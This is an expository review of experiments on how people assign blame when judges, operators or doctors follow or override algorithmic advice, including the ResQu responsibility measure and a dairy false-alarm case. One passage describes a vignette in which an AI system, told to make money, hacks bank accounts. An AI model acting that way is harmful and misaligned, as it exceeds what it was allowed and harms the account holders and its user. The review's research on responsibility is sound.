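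In March 2022, Ozer and colleagues repeated the three most important versions with a third sample of 1,423 people. Blame again rose slightly whether the judge followed or overrode the algorithm, but neither increase was significant. The sample was large enough to detect the earlier effects. With about 474 people per version, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations would almost certainly have been significant, so the earlier increases were probably overestimates. However, 60% of the people who started the third survey failed its attention check, so those who remained may not represent the public as well as the original sample did.

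### Trust in experts and the duty to judge

An average effect can be near zero because people react in opposite ways. In the third sample, Ozer and colleagues also asked respondents how much they trusted seven kinds of expert. Those with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least when the judge overrode the algorithm, and about 17% less when the judge followed it. The relationship between trust and blame was not statistically significant on its own in the version where the judge followed the algorithm.

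This makes sense if people see the algorithm as another expert. Those who trust experts would think the judge should have listened, while those who distrust them would think the judge was entitled to ignore the advice. Overriding the algorithm drew more blame than deciding alone only among the most trusting respondents, who were a minority. Surden's argument may therefore be right about some of the public. An elected judge cannot choose which voters assign blame, but one elected in a place where people distrust experts would have little to fear from overriding an algorithm.

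Ozer and colleagues also tested why following the algorithm might increase blame. They asked respondents whether the decision reflected the judge's own evaluation or the algorithm's, and which it should have reflected. People who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and people who said this blamed the judge more. Respondents often stressed in their comments that judging was the judge's job, with remarks such as "they hold the office".

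Ozer and colleagues estimated that this belief accounted for about 66% of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but the extra blame was small. The part they attributed to the belief was 1.7% of the blame scale, which implies a total increase of about 2.6%, and they could not distinguish that total from zero. Respondents also answered the questions about judgment after learning of the death, so already blaming the judge might have led some of them to say that the judge should have thought harder.

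Ozer and colleagues recommend that judges be able to explain why an algorithm influenced them, instead of just repeating its conclusion. This seems sensible if people object to judges deferring to an algorithm instead of using their own judgment. But the judge in the story gives no reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation would reduce the blame.

### How much does the person contribute?

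Calling a judge or operator responsible can mean that the person had a duty, deserved blame or caused the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of causal responsibility, which they call comparative human responsibility. It is the share of a person's decisions that the automated system's output does not explain.

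If X is the person's action and Y is the system's output, then

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of the person's actions, a measure of how uncertain an outsider would be about what the person will do:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub> p(x).

For a yes-or-no action, it is 1 when both actions are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider knows the system's output.

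Suppose an alarm goes off for half of the items on a production line, and a worker decides which items to reject. If the worker rejects exactly the items that set off the alarm, anyone who knows whether the alarm sounded can predict the worker's decision, so H(X | Y) is 0 and the worker's responsibility is 0%. If the worker ignores the alarm and rejects half of the items for other reasons, knowing whether it sounded doesn't help predict the decision, and the worker's responsibility is 100%.

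If the worker goes along with the alarm 90% of the time, whether it sounds or not, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 = 0.47.

When the worker agrees with the alarm 90% of the time, H(X) is still 1, so the worker's responsibility is 47%, which is surprisingly high. At 99% agreement, it falls to 8%.

The formula measures a worker's influence, regardless of how good the worker's decisions are. A worker who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin would score 100%, and one who blindly followed a terrible alarm would score 0%. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot settle who caused a particular accident. For judging operators, the more useful figure is the score a perfectly rational person would get by making the best possible use of the system, which Douer and Meyer call theoretical responsibility. This figure is low when the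 system is much better than the person, because a rational person would nearly always follow it.

### A false alarm in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor indicates that a full container is empty. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can climb up and look inside first, but this takes 15 minutes and costs the factory 750 shekels in lost production.

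Operators thought they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. But the sensors are so reliable that even when an operator thinks the container is still full, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Checking would then cost an average of 748 shekels in unnecessary delay, compared with an expected loss of about 11 shekels from pressing the button.

The factory has roughly 3,900 correct alerts a month for each false one. If operators checked whenever their memory disagreed with an alert, they would spend about 290,000 shekels a month on about 390 unnecessary checks to prevent most of a loss of about 5,000 shekels. The best policy is to always press the button, so the operator's theoretical responsibility is zero.

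Douer and colleagues then had five people at the factory read a story about an operator who immediately followed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor considered the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings.

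In another story, an operator doubted an alert and went to check, but the alert was correct. Most of the five approved of the check, yet three still held the operator responsible for the delay. An operator at this factory might reasonably conclude that blame was unavoidable, and that a wasted 15 minutes was easier to defend than a tank of green milk. Blame would then encourage operators to check unnecessarily rather than defer to the system to protect themselves.

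Five people are too few to show a general tendency, and Douer and colleagues call their answers anecdotal. The managers also had a better argument than the calculation suggests. In the story, the supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts four hours. Anyone who knew this had much stronger evidence against the alert than an operator's ordinary memory would provide. The managers thought the operator should have called the supervisor, an option the calculation leaves out. But the operator may not have known that the supervisor had just filled the container, and a phone call is easier to recommend after learning which of 3,900 alerts was false.

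### Watching someone else use an alert

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) compares users and observers more carefully, in a laboratory setting. Sixty engineering students worked in pairs. One student decided which rectangles of varying height represented defective products, with help from a red or green signal, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair used two alert systems, one about as accurate as the student working alone and one much more accurate.

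After using each system, both students separately rated how much the user had contributed to the decisions, from 1 to 7.

| | Less accurate system (69% right) | More accurate system (87% right) |
|---|---|---|
| User's theoretical responsibility | 69% | 12% |
| User's actual responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| User's own rating | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observer's rating | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Users relied too little on the better system. Douer and Meyer's figures imply that users were right about 81% of the time with it, but would have been right 87% of the time if they had always followed its signal.

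Observers distinguished less between the two systems than users did. They lowered their responsibility ratings by 1.1 points for the better system, while users lowered theirs by 2.0. Observers did not rate users as more responsible overall. When asked at the end which system the user had relied on more, users strongly favoured the better one, but observers saw only a slight difference.

Observers can see each click but not how much the signal influenced the decision. This could explain why they pay too little attention to the system, a mistake similar to the fundamental attribution error. Douer and Meyer suspect that managers, who watch less closely than these observers did, would make the mistake more often and blame users who were right to trust the system.

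That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Participants rated how much the user had contributed and did not have to assign blame for an accident. An earlier experiment with 60 students, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), found no comparable gap. Students who had used the systems themselves rated another person's responsibility much as they rated their own, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the questions. Perhaps people judge users more fairly after doing the task themselves.

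*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a survey about an accident involving a partly automated car. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were. They also rated whether the driver could have taken control in time. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. So observers can misjudge responsibility even when they notice the machine's influence.

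### When people blame the machine

People do blame machines in other vignette experiments, especially when the machine chooses what to do. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and rated it better able to foresee the harm (67.9 on average, compared with 38.1 for the user). The user had asked for something harmless and never saw a recommendation to hack anyone, so the case is very different from that of a judge who reads an algorithm's advice and signs the order.

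Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* thought a supervisor was more responsible, and deserved more punishment, when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. An organisation that adds a human reviewer may therefore give the public someone to blame, whether or not the reviewer can catch the system's mistakes. Douer and Meyer borrow the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, after the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash.

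In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine both acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, blaming one more meant blaming the other less. Ozer and colleagues found no such trade-off, possibly because their algorithm only gave advice and the judge made the decision.

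Of these recent experiments, only *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* compares people who followed AI advice with people who defied it. Observers divided responsibility between an adviser and a decision-maker on a scale where 50 meant equal shares. When someone followed advice to act generously, observers gave a human adviser 37.5 and an AI adviser 35.0, so they held the decision-maker mainly responsible in both cases. When someone defied the advice, it made no difference whether it had come from a human or an AI. Observers thought people who followed a human were slightly less responsible than people who followed an AI, but did not punish them less.

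### Why doctors and judges might fare differently

Mock jurors were clearly harsher on a radiologist who had overridden an AI that turned out to be right, but the judge in Ozer's experiment drew little or no extra blame for overriding the algorithm. Following the advice did not significantly protect either the radiologist or the judge, so the findings differ mainly on overriding.

One possible reason is that jurors can infer that a bleed was visible if an AI found it, but observers cannot infer that a judge could have foreseen a death from an algorithm's recommendation of prison for a repeat drunk driver. Ozer's respondents could also see for themselves that the driver was a bad risk, so they may have learned little from the recommendation.

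Researchers have tested part of this explanation in medicine, where telling jurors the AI's error rates made them more lenient in the brain-bleed case. Ozer's respondents learned only that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed the algorithm, not what its error rate was.

Neither group of experiments can separate the effect of following advice from the effect of receiving bad advice. Each story about the judge or a missed abnormality offers two choices and ends in a mistake, so anyone who followed the advice received wrong advice, and anyone who overrode it received correct advice. Experimenters could separate the two effects by asking participants to judge the decision before they learn how it turned out.

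The questions also differed, since mock jurors decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care and Ozer's respondents rated blame. Good advice from an approved system is relevant to what a careful professional would have done, so it could affect a verdict on care without changing how angry people feel about a death. Respondents could also give the judge, the algorithm and the probation officer high blame ratings at the same time, whereas a juror had to choose a side. The experiment on generous and selfish behaviour shows that judgments of responsibility and punishment can differ slightly, but no published experiment seems to have measured both blame and liability for the same doctor or judge.

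People may also expect different things of radiologists and judges. They may see a radiologist who ignores a correct warning as failing to find what is on the scan, and a judge who defers to a computer as failing to exercise judgment. This would fit the finding by Meier and colleagues that people blame those who break norms. But patients also think less of doctors who rely on computers, so judges are not the only professionals expected to think for themselves. Ozer and colleagues measured trust in experts in general, not respect for judges, and the main radiology experiments did not compare doctors with any other profession.

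Finally, the harm came about differently. A drunk driver killed the pedestrian, and some respondents may have thought that no repeat offender should get probation, whatever an algorithm recommended. The radiologist's patients had no other obvious culprit. Nobody has tested whether this difference matters. An experiment could compare a psychiatrist who discharges a patient with a judge who releases a defendant, each against an algorithm's advice. If the patient and the defendant then killed someone in the same way, and respondents answered the same questions about blame and the duty of care, any difference in their answers would be much easier to attribute to the profession.
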